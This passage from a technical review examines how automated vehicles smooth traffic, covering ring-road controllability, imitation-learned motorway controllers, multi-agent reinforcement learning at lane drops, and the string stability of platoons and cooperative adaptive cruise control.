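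The ring is not fully controllable, because the spacings between cars always add up to its length. In general, the single autonomous car can control the other $2n-1$ combinations of spacing and speed. In one special case of driver behaviour it can control only $n$ of them, but disturbances in the rest die out on their own. The car can therefore stabilise the ring however many human drivers share it. The proof uses a linear approximation, which holds for small disturbances around steady traffic, but the controller also worked in simulations with a nonlinear driver model.

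One controlled car can also raise the speed of all the others somewhat. If it follows closely, it leaves more room for the human drivers, who then go faster. On a ring of length $L$ with $n$ cars, the human drivers' spacing must stay below $L/(n-1)$, because at that spacing the controlled car would have no road left. This limits their speed. With 20 cars on a 400-metre ring, Zheng and colleagues increased the steady speed from 15 to 16 m/s. In their driver model, the limit is about 16.7 m/s.

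This gain would be dangerous in practice. At 16 m/s the human drivers in the model each need 20.6 metres, which leaves 7.9 metres for the controlled car. The model ignores vehicle length, so a five-metre car in that space would follow less than 3 metres behind the next one at nearly 60 km/h. The controlled car can remove waves without following this closely.

The proof also assumes much more information than a radar provides, because the controller of Zheng and colleagues uses the spacing and speed of every vehicle on the ring. *Controllability Analysis and Optimal Control of Mixed Traffic Flow* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to drivers who behave differently from one another, and finds that one autonomous car can stabilise almost any mix of them. The paper also presents a controller that receives data from only five vehicles ahead and five behind. On a simulated ring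 with 19 human drivers, this controller removed a wave within about 100 seconds.

Data on ten neighbouring cars is still shared information, and it had a measurable benefit. When another car braked suddenly, FollowerStopper and the PI controller both at times left more than 50 metres in front of the controlled car, which would encourage drivers in other lanes to cut in. The controller with the neighbours' data kept a moderate gap. Wang and colleagues caution that they had not carefully tuned the two older controllers for this ring.

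### From the ring to an open road

A controlled car loses much of this influence on a straight road. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) points out that a car on a ring can change the speed at which all the traffic settles, while a car on a straight road that drives more slowly than the vehicle ahead falls behind. It affects only the traffic behind it. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that their controllability results may not hold on a straight road.

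Kreidieh, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic*, tested how well driving policies trained on a ring road transfer to a motorway. They trained the policies on simulated rings with one to four automated vehicles, then applied them without further training to a model of one mile of Interstate 210. Vehicles spent clearly less time standing still under policies trained with two automated vehicles on a longer ring than under those trained with one, and still longer rings brought little further improvement.

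Lane changes also affected how well policies transferred from the ring to the motorway. Policies trained on rings without lane changes followed too closely on the motorway and passed waves on to the drivers behind. The researchers simulated lane changes by making vehicles appear and disappear at random during training, which greatly improved the transfer. When this happened four times as often as on the motorway, the cars became overcautious and left large gaps in free-flowing traffic.

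### Copying a driver who knows the speed ahead

A year later, in *Learning energy-efficient driving behaviors by imitating experts*, Kreidieh, Fu and Bayen (2022) used the same mile of Interstate 210 to test whether memory could replace a message about traffic ahead. They built an expert controller that received the downstream speed, then trained a student controller to copy it without that information.

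Between 1,900 and 2,300 vehicles an hour entered each lane of the simulated road. A speed limit of 5, 6 or 7 m/s on the last 100 metres represented slow traffic beyond the exit. With human drivers, the vehicles bunched up and stop-and-go waves spread back along the road. After an hour of simulated traffic, the researchers replaced 5 per cent of the vehicles with automated ones.

The expert is the FollowerStopper controller, with its desired speed $U$ set to the downstream speed. By driving at the speed of traffic at the exit, the car holds back the vehicles behind it, much like the moving ramp meters in the Bay Bridge model.

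The student is a neural network that receives the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them, both now and at every two seconds over the previous ten. Kreidieh and colleagues expected that the way a car repeatedly approaches and falls back from the vehicle ahead would indicate how its speed compares with a speed the traffic could sustain.

The student learned through DAgger (dataset aggregation). Training started with 30,000 examples of the expert's driving. The student then drove, and the researchers recorded what the expert would have done in each situation the student got into. They added 7,500 of these examples after each of 100 rounds of training. The expert does not make the student's mistakes, so a student that only watched the expert would never learn to recover from them.

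At first, the expert could not teach recovery either. FollowerStopper holds its desired speed however large the gap becomes, so a student that had fallen far behind would learn that nothing was wrong. Kreidieh and colleagues changed the last line of the rule to

$$v^{\text{cmd}} = U + 0.001\,(\Delta x - \Delta x_3)^2,$$

with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second. Behind a vehicle at the same speed, this adds about 1.2 m/s at a gap of 40 metres and 5.5 m/s at 80 metres.

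Training adjusts the student to minimise the squared difference between its action and the expert's. The best possible student therefore gives the expert's average action, given everything in its history $h$:

$$\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[a_{\text{expert}}(v,\Delta x,v_{\text{ahead}},U)\mid h\big].$$

The copy can be exact if the history determines $U$. When the history contains little information about $U$, the student drives as if $U$ had some middle value.

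The student copied the expert almost perfectly. Vehicles on the road averaged 34.5 miles per gallon with the expert, 34.4 with the student and 29.6 with human drivers only. Both controllers cut fuel per mile by about 14 per cent, according to a consumption model fitted to data from a Toyota RAV4. The average size of accelerations and decelerations fell from 0.604 m/s² to 0.242 with the expert and 0.240 with the student.

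About 2 per cent fewer vehicles got through with either controller. The exit was equally slow whoever was driving, so there was probably little flow to gain. In the merge and the Bay Bridge model, by contrast, the automated cars prevented a loss of capacity.

### How much the memory contributed

Kreidieh and colleagues also trained a student without history, which received only the three current numbers. Its fuel economy and flow stayed close to the expert's, but waves appeared more often and its average acceleration was 0.278 m/s², 15 per cent above the expert's. It still achieved about 90 per cent of the expert's reduction from the human figure of 0.604 m/s².

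One reason may be that there was little to infer. The downstream limit in training was always 5, 6 or 7 m/s, so a student that assumed 6 m/s would be off by at most 1 m/s. Errors of that size still allowed large savings on Stern and colleagues' ring. A road where the right speed could be anything from 5 to 25 m/s would be a harder test of memory.

Removing the gap correction did more visible damage. Without it, the student left large gaps in several lanes, human drivers changed lanes around them, and the neighbouring lanes became dense enough for new waves to spread. Good information about the speed ahead would not have prevented this, because the expert had taught the student the wrong behaviour.

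The researchers then tested different traffic conditions without retraining. The student did slightly worse than the expert when 2.5 per cent of vehicles were automated, but better at rates above the 5 per cent used in training. They also varied how strongly human drivers accelerated and how readily they changed lanes. When these changes were large, the student fell behind the expert, but it still improved on human traffic wherever the expert did. Performance dropped less for the student with memory than for the one without.

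One would expect this pattern if the student is inferring the downstream speed. It learned to do so from past speeds and gaps produced by the human driving behaviour in its training. If human drivers accelerate harder than they did in training, the same speeds and gaps can correspond to a different downstream speed. The expert does not have this problem because it receives the downstream speed directly.

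### When history cannot replace a message

The simulated motorway suited a student with memory particularly well, because the downstream speed stayed the same throughout a run and traffic had an hour to adjust to it before the automated cars took over. By then, the vehicles around each automated car had long been reacting to the slow exit.

A sudden blockage, by contrast, affects an approaching car only when the wave it causes reaches that car. *Stop-and-go wave super-resolution reconstruction via iterative refinement* (2024) reports an average speed of about 12 miles per hour (5.4 m/s) for wave fronts in its reference data. In traffic moving at 6 m/s, a car one kilometre from a newly blocked lane would meet the wave after about 88 seconds. Even sensors with a clear view of 200 metres would not detect it for the first 70 seconds.

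During that time the nearby vehicles move just as they would on a clear road. For any history $h$ that the car could have recorded,

$$P(h \mid \text{blocked}) = P(h \mid \text{clear}), \quad\text{so}\quad P(\text{blocked} \mid h) = P(\text{blocked}).$$

The history does not change the probability of a blockage, even with a longer memory or a larger network, but a single speed reading from the blocked stretch could.

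In an intermediate case, the downstream limit on the simulated road might fall from 7 to 5 m/s during a run. The expert could respond at once, but the student would continue as before until the slower traffic reached it, and its ten seconds of history would then mix old and new conditions. Neither controller's published results include such a change.

Recent designs still differ in how much information they give the car. The controller in *Traffic smoothing through automated vehicle control with optimal parameter selection* (2025) uses only the spacing and relative speed measured by on-board sensors, and does not estimate conditions further ahead. The car changes speed less sharply than the vehicle in front, which can weaken a traffic wave, but it cannot adjust its speed before one arrives.

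*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) describes a controller by Coifman and Liu that plans the car's speed in advance, using information from a group of vehicles downstream. It assumes that their speed pattern will travel backwards at a fixed wave speed, and it updates the plan as new data arrive.

*Transforming Police-Car Swerving for Mitigating Isolated Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2026) describes a method that needs even less equipment. A single roadside detector measures how long a wave takes to pass, and a vehicle waiting upstream then enters the traffic and drives slowly enough to absorb it. One detector cannot easily measure the wave's speed, so the simulation assumes 15 km/h. At that speed, the wave takes four minutes to reach a point one kilometre upstream. The detector warns of the wave, but the driver still judges the speed of the arriving traffic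 by watching the vehicle they will follow.

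## Lane drops: system-level information used only in training, and messages between vehicles

Researchers training a car in a simulator have information that the car may lack on the road, such as the traffic speed a kilometre ahead. In the Interstate 210 experiments, Kreidieh and colleagues used this information by training the car to copy an expert that had it. Most recent work instead uses system-level information to score the car's actions during training, and the car then drives without that information. Researchers call this approach central training with distributed execution. They have often tested it at lane drops, where a road loses one or more lanes and traffic has to merge.

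### Training with data on the whole road

The usual method trains two neural networks together. The actor is the policy and takes in only what one car observes. The critic takes in the state $s$ of the whole road and estimates $V(s)$, the total future reward, with later rewards discounted. Because the two networks receive different information, the design is an asymmetric actor-critic. Training repeats four steps:

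1. Each automated car feeds its own observations into a copy of the actor and picks an action.
2. The simulator moves the traffic forward to a new state $s'$ and computes the reward $r$.
3. The algorithm compares the outcome with the critic's estimate: $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$.
4. If $\delta$ is positive, the algorithm makes the chosen actions more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. It also corrects the critic's estimate.

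Suppose the critic assigns the present state a value of 40 points. A car waits before the bottleneck, and the reward for that step is zero because no vehicle leaves the road. But the queue ahead begins to clear, and the critic assigns the new state a value of 43. With $\gamma = 0.98$, $\delta$ is $0.98 \times 43 - 40 = 2.14$, so waiting becomes more likely. Without a critic, the algorithm could not credit the car until the extra vehicles had left the road.

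After training, the researchers discard the critic and install only the actor in the cars, so nobody then has to measure the state of the whole road.

A shared reward causes a further difficulty, the credit assignment problem. If ten cars act and traffic improves, $\delta$ is positive for all ten, including any that made matters worse. Irshayyid (2024), in *Highway Merging Control Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses a counterfactual baseline to separate their contributions:

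$$A_i = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a_i' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s,(a_{-i},a_i'))\big].$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after the joint action $a$, and $a_{-i}$ is the actions of all cars except car $i$. The second term, the baseline, is the average of $Q$ over the actions car $i$ might have taken, with the other cars' actions held fixed. Suppose a car is equally likely to merge now, which earns the group 10 points, or to wait, which earns 14. The baseline is 12, so waiting scores +2 and merging −2. If a distant car's choice doesn't affect the total, its score is zero whatever the others achieve.

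None of this gives the car more information while it is driving. The same observation $o$ can occur in many states of the road, so training can only fit the actor to the average score over those states, $\mathbb{E}[A(s,a)\mid o]$. In the ramp example from the first section, a critic with data on the ramp could score each decision correctly, but an actor without those data would still do best by always slowing. It would need a message in order to slow only when a car was about to join.

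### A changing number of neighbours

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs, but the number of vehicles around a car keeps changing. *Agent-Agnostic Centralized Training for Decentralized Multi-Agent Cooperative Driving* (Yan, König and Burgard, 2024) handles this with attention, whereas Cui and colleagues filled empty places with zeros. In its three-vehicle example, vehicle 2 is about to join a motorway in dense traffic, and either automated vehicle 1 can make room by changing lanes or automated vehicle 3 can by slowing down.

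In an attention network, the same small network converts the features of each vehicle $j$ into two lists of numbers, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The features of the car that is deciding produce a third list, the query $q$. Each vehicle then receives a weight

$$w_j = \frac{m_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l m_l \exp(q\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists and the mask $m_j$ is 1 for vehicles within range and 0 for all others. The network adds up the values $v_j$, each multiplied by its weight. The sum has the same length for two vehicles as for twenty.

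Suppose vehicle 1 is deciding, and the term $q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ is 1.1 for vehicle 2 and 0 for vehicle 3. The exponentials are about 3 and 1, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If vehicle 3 moves out of range, its weight falls to 0 and vehicle 2's rises to 1. If instead a fourth vehicle arrives with a term of 0 while vehicle 3 is still in range, the weights become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

A graph network can use the same kind of weights, but only along specified links between vehicles. Liu and colleagues use one in DIACC, their 2026 controller for mixed traffic at bottlenecks. For example, one graph links vehicle 1 to human-driven vehicle 2 and contains their recent movements. Another links vehicle 1 to automated vehicle 3 and also contains vehicle 3's previous decision, which vehicle 3 has to transmit. The critic's graph covers every vehicle on the road and links each one to its neighbours.

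### How far ahead the cars need information

Yan and colleagues tested their method in SUMO on a motorway ramp, two kinds of intersection, and the lane drop from the Bay Bridge study. Each automated car near the bottleneck chooses once a second between changing lanes and driving at one of four target speeds. The reward depends on how many vehicles leave the road and how long they have been travelling.

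In the distributed versions, each car receives data on vehicles within 50 or 100 metres. In the central version, every car receives data on the whole road, and the network also combines the automated cars' features as it computes their actions. All versions use the same critic design. The table shows the percentage of vehicles that got through the lane drop at an inflow of 2,500 vehicles an hour, averaged over five training runs.

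| Share of vehicles automated | Distributed, 50 m | Distributed, 100 m | Central, whole road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.0 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 69.2 | 79.2 | 81.2 |
| 40% | 71.8 | 81.8 | 81.2 |
| 80% | 71.4 | 84.5 | 83.4 |

With human drivers only, 62.3 per cent of vehicles got through. When at least 10 per cent of vehicles were automated, extending the range from 50 to 100 metres raised the share getting through by 7 to 13 percentage points. Extending it further, to the whole road, changed the result by at most 2 points. A critic with full information did not make up for having a range of 50 metres instead of 100.

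However, the 50-metre results are probably too low. They fall from 75.0 to 70.6 per cent when the share of automated cars doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, even though the additional cars could have driven much like human drivers. Part of the gap between the 50-metre and 100-metre results may therefore come from poor training.

The distributed cars also rely on some shared information. A neighbour's features include whether it is running the learned policy and, if it is automated, how long it has been travelling. Radar and cameras cannot measure either of these. The simulation also did not let vehicles block each other's view.

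On the other roads, the longer range made no consistent difference, and central control was sometimes worse. At the three-way intersection, with 40 per cent of vehicles automated and an inflow of 2,500, 60.6 per cent of vehicles got through under central control and 68.1 per cent under distributed control. A perfect controller would ignore useless data, so the worse result is a failure of learning. Yan and colleagues suspect that data on distant vehicles made training harder while adding little useful information.

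A virtual traffic signal, which also used data on the whole intersection, let 86.1 per cent through. It had only a few signals to set, whereas the central car controller had to choose an action for every automated car. The poor result for central control at this intersection therefore reflects the size of the learning problem more than central decision-making itself.

No controller changed ramp throughput much until the researchers made the automated cars more cautious, accepting only large gaps and accelerating gently. With 80 per cent of vehicles automated, these cautious cars blocked the merging lane, and only about 30 per cent of the ramp traffic got through. Training the cars to cooperate roughly tripled that share but slightly lengthened journeys for automated cars already on the motorway.

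Yan and colleagues did not train a version without the central critic, so their results cannot show how much it contributed. Their distributed cars did better than those in the Bay Bridge study, but Yan's cars could also change lanes and had trained on traffic with varying inflow.

### A better critic at a crowded bottleneck

The DIACC study comes closer to isolating the critic's effect because it includes two versions with the same kind of actor. In both, each car receives data on itself, its six nearest neighbours, the road layout and the traffic in its own and adjacent lanes. One version trains with an ordinary central critic, and the other with a critic that uses the graph of all vehicles. Since the cars have the same information when they drive, any difference in results should come from training.

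Liu and colleagues trained both versions on a 1.3-kilometre road with 10 automated and 15 human-driven vehicles, then tested them with other numbers of vehicles and on a road with the lane drops in different places. The table gives average speeds in metres per second.

| Capacity lost at the bottleneck | Vehicles | Share automated | Human drivers | Ordinary central critic | Graph critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
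| 25% | 20 | 40% | 16.3 | 21.4 | 19.3 |
| 25% | 25 | 40% | 16.1 | 20.8 | 19.0 |
| 25% | 30 | 30% | 15.2 | 18.7 | 18.5 |
| 25% | 40 | 20% | 15.0 | 15.6 | 17.2 |
| 50% | 40 | 20% | 8.4 | 10.8 | 12.7 |

In the last row, the full system raised speed by 4.3 m/s over human traffic. The learned actor with an ordinary critic produced 2.4 m/s of this gain, and replacing that critic with the graph critic added the other 1.9 m/s. Cars following SUMO's built-in rules for cooperative driving reached 10.5 m/s, so the learned actor with an ordinary critic was barely better than fixed rules. With only 20 or 25 vehicles and a mild bottleneck, the graph critic made traffic about 2 m/s slower.

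It also affected safety. In the last row, the probability of dangerous events, such as emergency braking and very small gaps, was 19 per cent with human drivers, 24 per cent with the ordinary critic and 9 per cent with the graph critic. But with 30 vehicles at the same bottleneck, the probability was 20 per cent with both the graph critic and human drivers.

The results do not show what a central critic adds compared with having none. Liu and colleagues also built a standard version without the graph-based actor. This version did worst in training, but they left it out of the speed comparison. They also did not test the actor without the neighbours' previous decisions as inputs. The 2.4 m/s therefore combines the effects of central training, a better network, shared information and a safety rule that overrides risky actions. The study reports speed but not outflow, so it could miss vehicles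 held up before the measured road.

### A central and a distributed merging controller

Irshayyid built both kinds of controller for a lane that ends, but tested them on different problems.

| | Central controller | Distributed controller |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 14 automated vehicles in two platoons | A changing number of automated cars merging into a lane of human-driven ones |
| Information while driving | Positions of all 14 vehicles | Own speed, distance to the lane's end, whether it has merged, and vehicles within 8 metres |
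| Decision | When each of four vehicles asks to merge | When the car itself asks to merge |
| Simulator | Purpose-built | SUMO |
| Comparison | All four ask to merge at once | Vehicles from the two lanes alternate, as in a zip |

The central controller did best at saving energy. When trained for that purpose, it used 21.2 megajoules instead of 91.5, but the merge took 27.1 seconds instead of 18.2. When trained to save time, it finished in 17.4 seconds, an improvement of only 4 per cent. It could handle only the fixed number of vehicles it was designed for.

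The distributed cars were trained with a central critic, which used attention to handle the changing number of cars. At a speed limit of 10 m/s, the best policy raised flow to 1,499 vehicles an hour, from 1,304 with the zip merge. At 20 m/s, a limit not used in training, it reached 2,135, or 60 per cent more than the zip merge. Part of that margin arises because the zip merge is a weak baseline at the higher limit, where its flow was only 29 vehicles an hour greater than at 10 m/s.

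Surprisingly, cars can do this with data only on vehicles within 8 metres, a range that is often empty when traffic is moving. One reason is that drivers in the main lane make room when a car asks to merge, so the request is a message between vehicles. Another is that the controller only has to choose when to send it.

System-level information in the reward increased traffic flow, mainly at the higher speed limit. Irshayyid trained one policy with a reward based on the speeds of each merging car and its neighbours, and another with a reward based on the speeds of all vehicles before the lane drop. The cars received the same information while driving under either policy. Flow was less than 1 per cent higher with the second policy than with the first at a limit of 10 m/s, but 7 per cent higher at 20 m/s. The second policy had learned to use both lanes for longer. Its cars merged mostly in the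 last 50 metres of the 300-metre lane, while those using the first policy merged mostly between 100 and 160 metres along it.

The counterfactual baseline also seems to have helped most when the reward covered all the traffic. The method with the baseline then finished training at about 217 points, compared with 195 for a standard method that has a central critic but no such baseline. When the reward was based on nearby speeds, the scores were 87.2 and 85.3. This makes sense because it is harder to tell what one car contributed when the reward covers more vehicles.

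Irshayyid also trained cars with a critic that received only one car's observations. They learned to merge, but their rewards were lower and varied more during training than with a central critic. This is the most direct evidence here for the value of a central critic, but it is weak. Each of these cars had its own reward instead of a shared one, so the scores are not strictly comparable, and the dissertation does not report their traffic flow. The cars also still learned from pooled experience and shared a single policy.

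### Choosing in turn

Cars that exchange messages can also coordinate while they drive. *Optimizing Highway Traffic Flow in Mixed Autonomy* (Liu, Xie and Xiong, 2025) simulates a motorway that narrows from three lanes to two. Automated cars adjust their speeds to control how quickly the traffic behind them reaches the bottleneck. These cars plan one after another, using a method called multi-agent rollout.

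Each car has a model that predicts traffic density in every section of the road. The first car searches for the speeds that would minimise the total time all vehicles spend on the road, assuming that the other automated cars will drive like human drivers. It sends its plan to the next car, which takes it into account when making its own plan, and so on. The cars repeat the round until the total time hardly changes. They then carry out the first step of their plans and start again.

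If each of $n$ cars has $S$ possible speeds and plans $N$ steps ahead, there are $S^{nN}$ joint plans. If the cars plan one at a time, they need at most $nS^N$ checks per round. For five cars with three speeds and three steps, that is at most 135 checks, compared with about 14 million joint plans. A sixth car adds at most 27 checks but multiplies the number of joint plans by 27.

Cars that plan simultaneously need equally few checks, but their decisions can conflict. Suppose two cars approach a gap, and the traffic penalty is 10 if both go, 8 if both wait and 6 if only one goes. Both initially plan to go. If they revise their plans at the same time, each assumes that the other will go, so both decide to wait. In the next round, each assumes that the other will wait, so both decide to go. If they choose in turn, the first decides to wait, the second learns this and keeps its plan to go, and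 the penalty falls to 6.

When cars choose in turn, the predicted cost cannot rise from one choice to the next, because each car can always keep its existing plan. Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that planning in turn never gives a worse result than planning simultaneously. The proof assumes that one car's new plan still helps after the next car has changed its own, which need not be true. Suppose the cost for three cars is 10 if none slows down, 9 if one does, 12 if two do and 5 if all three do. All three slow down if they plan simultaneously, which brings the cost to 5, but only the first slows down if they plan in turn, and the cost stays at 9.

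To reduce computation further, each car revises a shorter part of its plan as the plan improves and keeps the rest unchanged. With three speeds, revising 7 steps instead of 10 reduces the number of possible plans from 59,049 to 2,187. In simulations of a bottleneck on Shanghai's Hujin Expressway, Liu and colleagues found that the full method reduced average travel time and computing time compared with conventional predictive control.

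Fan and colleagues' intersection tests isolate the benefit of sharing intentions more clearly, because fewer vehicles crossed when the cars stopped sharing their choices.

The rollout method needs much more information than a list of intentions. Every car needs the density of traffic along the whole road and the latest plans of the other automated cars. Liu and colleagues assume that messages arrive instantly. The cars make their own decisions, but they need about as much information as a central computer would.

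Choosing in turn also takes time, since each car has to wait for the one before it. If planning and sending took 50 milliseconds per car, a round with 20 cars would take one second. Four rounds would take four seconds, during which a car at 25 m/s would travel 100 metres.

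## Platoons: what the first vehicle's broadcast adds to watching the car ahead

In a single lane without merging or overtaking, engineers can calculate almost exactly how much a message helps. A platoon is a line of automated cars that follow one another closely. Each car's radar measures the gap to the car ahead, and the first car, called the leader, may also broadcast its position to all the others. Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004), in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings*, consider central control impractical for medium and large platoons. Each car therefore chooses its own acceleration, and designs differ mainly in what information the car uses to do so.

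### How a disturbance passes down the line

Suppose the platoon leader brakes briefly, leaving the gap behind it one metre off its intended length. If every car passes on 1.1 times the error it receives, the error grows to about 6.7 metres after 20 more cars. If every car passes on 0.95 times the error, it shrinks to about 0.36 metres. In a string-stable platoon, this factor is at most 1.

The factor depends on how quickly the disturbance varies. Engineers treat a disturbance as a sum of regular oscillations and calculate a factor $|T(j\omega)|$ for each, where $\omega$ is the angular frequency. At 1 radian per second a cycle takes about six seconds, and at 0.1 it takes about a minute. String stability requires a factor of at most 1 at every frequency, because even slight growth from car to car compounds into a large oscillation in a long enough platoon.

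### Why a constant gap fails

Seiler and colleagues proved that a platoon cannot meet this requirement under the following assumptions:

- All cars have the same linear dynamics $H(s)$, which turn a command into a position by integrating twice, from acceleration to speed and from speed to position.
- All cars use the same linear control law $K(s)$, whose only input is the error in the gap to the car ahead.
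- The intended gap is constant, whatever the speed.

The variable $s$ comes from the Laplace transform, in which multiplying by $s$ differentiates with respect to time and dividing by $s$ integrates. Let $X_i$ be the distance of car $i$ from its intended place in the platoon, so its gap error is $E_i = X_{i-1} - X_i$. The proof has four steps.

1. Each car's position follows from its own gap error, $X_i = HK\,E_i$. Substituting this for both cars in the gap error gives

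$$E_i = \frac{HK}{1+HK}\,E_{i-1} = T(s)\,E_{i-1}.$$

2. For very slow disturbances, the two integrations make $HK$ extremely large, so $T$ approaches 1.
3. For very fast disturbances, $T$ approaches 0, because a car cannot follow rapid jitter.
4. If the controlled car is stable, a theorem related to Bode's integral requires

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|T(j\omega)|\,\frac{d\omega}{\omega^2} \ge 0.$$

The logarithm is negative where errors shrink and positive where they grow. High frequencies contribute a negative amount, so others must contribute a positive one, which means $|T|$ exceeds 1 at some frequency.

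For example, suppose the car ahead speeds up from 20 to 25 m/s, and the next car does the same one second later. The second car is now five metres too far back. To restore a constant gap, it has to drive faster than 25 m/s for a while, perhaps at 26 m/s for five seconds. The car behind it then has to respond to a rise to 26 m/s by going faster still.

In Seiler and colleagues' example, the error grows from one car to the next by a factor that peaks at 1.21, for oscillations that repeat about every seven seconds. Over 20 cars, that would multiply an error by 45. They also simulated six cars meant to keep five-metre gaps as the leader accelerated from rest to 20 m/s in 12 seconds. The cars furthest back had the largest gap errors. Commands to the engine and brakes grow in the same way, so in a longer platoon the rear cars would reach their physical limits or collide.

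Farnam and Sarlette (2018), in *About strong string stability of a vehicle chain with time-headway control*, note that the limit also applies to linear controllers that use the distances to a few cars ahead, not just the one directly in front.

The theorem does not give the size of the amplification, which can be small. An idealised car that responds instantly, with $H = 1/s^2$ and $K = s + 0.01$, matches the speed of the car ahead firmly but corrects the gap very gently. Its amplification factor peaks at only 1.009, which compounds to 1.2 over 20 cars and 2.4 over 100. However, a gap error takes about 100 seconds to shrink by two-thirds. A short platoon could perhaps tolerate the amplification, but close following would be risky with such slow corrections.

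### Adding the leader's position

If the leader broadcasts its position, each car can correct two errors at once, one relative to the car ahead and one relative to its proper place behind the leader. To calculate that place, it must know its number in the line. With control laws $K_p$ for the car ahead and $K_l$ for the leader, the factor becomes

$$T_{lp}(s) = \frac{HK_p}{1+H(K_p+K_l)}.$$

For very slow disturbances, this factor approaches $K_p/(K_p+K_l)$ instead of 1, so the integral no longer forces amplification. Seiler and colleagues divided their original control law equally between the two errors, which halved the factor at every frequency. Its peak fell from 1.21 to 0.605, so an error shrinks to 13 per cent of its size after four more cars.

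If a share $w$ of the control effort goes to the leader's position, the peak is $1.21(1-w)$, so any share above about 17 per cent, well short of an equal split, brings it below 1. A car that used only the leader's position would pass on no gap errors, but it would fail to react if the car directly ahead slowed because of a fault. Seiler and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between disturbance propagation and safety.

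The broadcast also helps when every car is disturbed separately, for instance by gusts of wind. Seiler and colleagues proved that, with the broadcast, the combined effect stays within a limit that does not depend on the number of cars. No such limit exists without the broadcast. With a peak of 0.605, the limit is about five times the effect of a disturbance to one car on its own gap.

### A gap that grows with speed

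A car can also escape the theorem by using its own speed, which requires no message. Under a time-gap rule, the intended gap is a standstill distance $r_0$ plus the speed multiplied by a time gap $h$:

$$e_i = x_{i-1} - x_i - r_0 - h\,v_i, \qquad T(s) = \frac{K(s)}{s^2 + (1+hs)K(s)}.$$

In the earlier example, a car with a one-second time gap should be five metres further back at 25 m/s than at 20 m/s. The five metres it lost are now part of its intended gap, so it never has to exceed 25 m/s. The feedback loop then has one integration instead of two, so the integral theorem no longer applies.

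For a control law $K(s) = cs + k$, where $k$ is the acceleration per metre of gap error and $c$ the acceleration per metre per second of change in that error, Farnam and Sarlette give the condition that the time gap $h$ must exceed $\sqrt{2/k}$, provided that $k > 2c^2$. With $k = 1$ and $c = 0.7$, the gap must exceed 1.41 seconds. Stronger corrections allow a shorter gap but make the ride rougher.

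At 30 m/s, a gap of 1.41 seconds is 42 metres. A lane of five-metre cars at that spacing carries about 2,280 vehicles an hour, while constant gaps of five metres would in theory allow 10,800. The leader's broadcast therefore saves a great deal of road space, at least in a platoon that never has to open gaps for merging vehicles.

The time-gap rule also gives a weaker guarantee than its factor suggests. Farnam and Sarlette proved that it can keep each car's gap error within a fixed limit even if every car is disturbed. But with any controller whose response to a steady error is bounded, the sum of squared errors over all the cars can still grow without limit as the platoon gets longer, because a disturbance to the leader fades too slowly along the line. *About string stability of a vehicle chain with unidirectional controller* (2018) reports that a controller that also adds up past errors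 can keep this sum within a fixed limit. The limit on each car's gap error is probably what matters for passengers.

### Cooperative adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) uses radar or a laser sensor to keep a time gap to the car ahead. In cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), the car ahead also transmits its acceleration or the target speed set by its controller. The car behind can then start braking at the same time, before the gap has visibly changed.

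A simple version sets the acceleration $u_i$ by

$$h\,\dot u_i + u_i = u_{i-1} + k\,e_i + c\,\dot e_i.$$

Each car smoothly adjusts its acceleration towards the value received from the car ahead, plus a correction for its own gap. If messages arrive instantly, an oscillation is multiplied by $1/(1+hs)$ from one car to the next, where $h$ is the time gap. The size of this factor is below 1 for any positive time gap. At a gap of 0.6 seconds, each car reduces an oscillation that repeats every seven seconds to about 87 per cent of its size in the car ahead.

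*Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control in Real Traffic Situations* (Milanés, Shladover and colleagues, 2014) compared the two systems on a public highway with four production cars. The first car followed a programmed speed profile between 25.5 and 29.5 m/s, with increasingly sharp changes. With the factory ACC at its shortest gap setting, 1.1 seconds, the last car braked at 0.3 g when the first had braked at only 0.1 g (about 1 m/s²). The last car was still accelerating while the first was braking.

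That is a factor of about 1.44 per car. The car's speed controller could brake at no more than about 0.28 g, so the driver of a fifth car would probably have had to intervene. Milanés and colleagues write that this ACC was designed with string stability in mind and was more stable than some other systems on sale.

With cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) and a gap of only 0.6 seconds, the last car braked less than the first. This result is stronger because the shorter gap should have made it harder to achieve. But the test does not show which message was responsible. The CACC cars received the target speed of the car ahead and also corrected their position relative to the first car, giving that correction less than half the weight of the one for the car ahead. Their control law also differed from the factory system's. The test had only three followers, so it does not show how a platoon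 of 20 would behave.

### Chosen gaps and road capacity

Shorter gaps increase capacity only if drivers accept them. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, Nowakowski, Shladover and colleagues (2011) lent cars to 16 members of the public, who commuted with ordinary ACC for about a week and a half and then with CACC for a few days.

| | ACC | CACC |
|---|---|---|
| Available time gaps | 1.1 to 2.2 s | 0.6 to 1.1 s |
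| Average chosen gap | 1.54 s | 0.71 s |
| Most used by | 9 of 16 drivers at 1.1 s | 15 of 16 drivers at 0.6 or 0.7 s |

The difference in average gaps is partly due to the settings, which overlap only at 1.1 seconds. The drivers' choices with CACC are more informative. All but one mostly used gaps well below the longest CACC setting, even though the system returned to that setting whenever it was switched on. When driving manually, most of the 16 drivers spent the most time at gaps of 1.1 seconds or more. The test may still overstate acceptance, because a researcher sat in the CACC car and the drivers followed an experiment car.

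At 30 m/s, a lane of five-metre cars would carry about 2,100 vehicles an hour with gaps of 1.54 seconds, and about 4,100 with gaps of 0.71 seconds. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) to Form High-Performance Vehicle Streams*, cite earlier simulations with similar results: capacity rose from the standard 2,200 to almost 4,000 when every car had CACC, but changed little with ACC alone.

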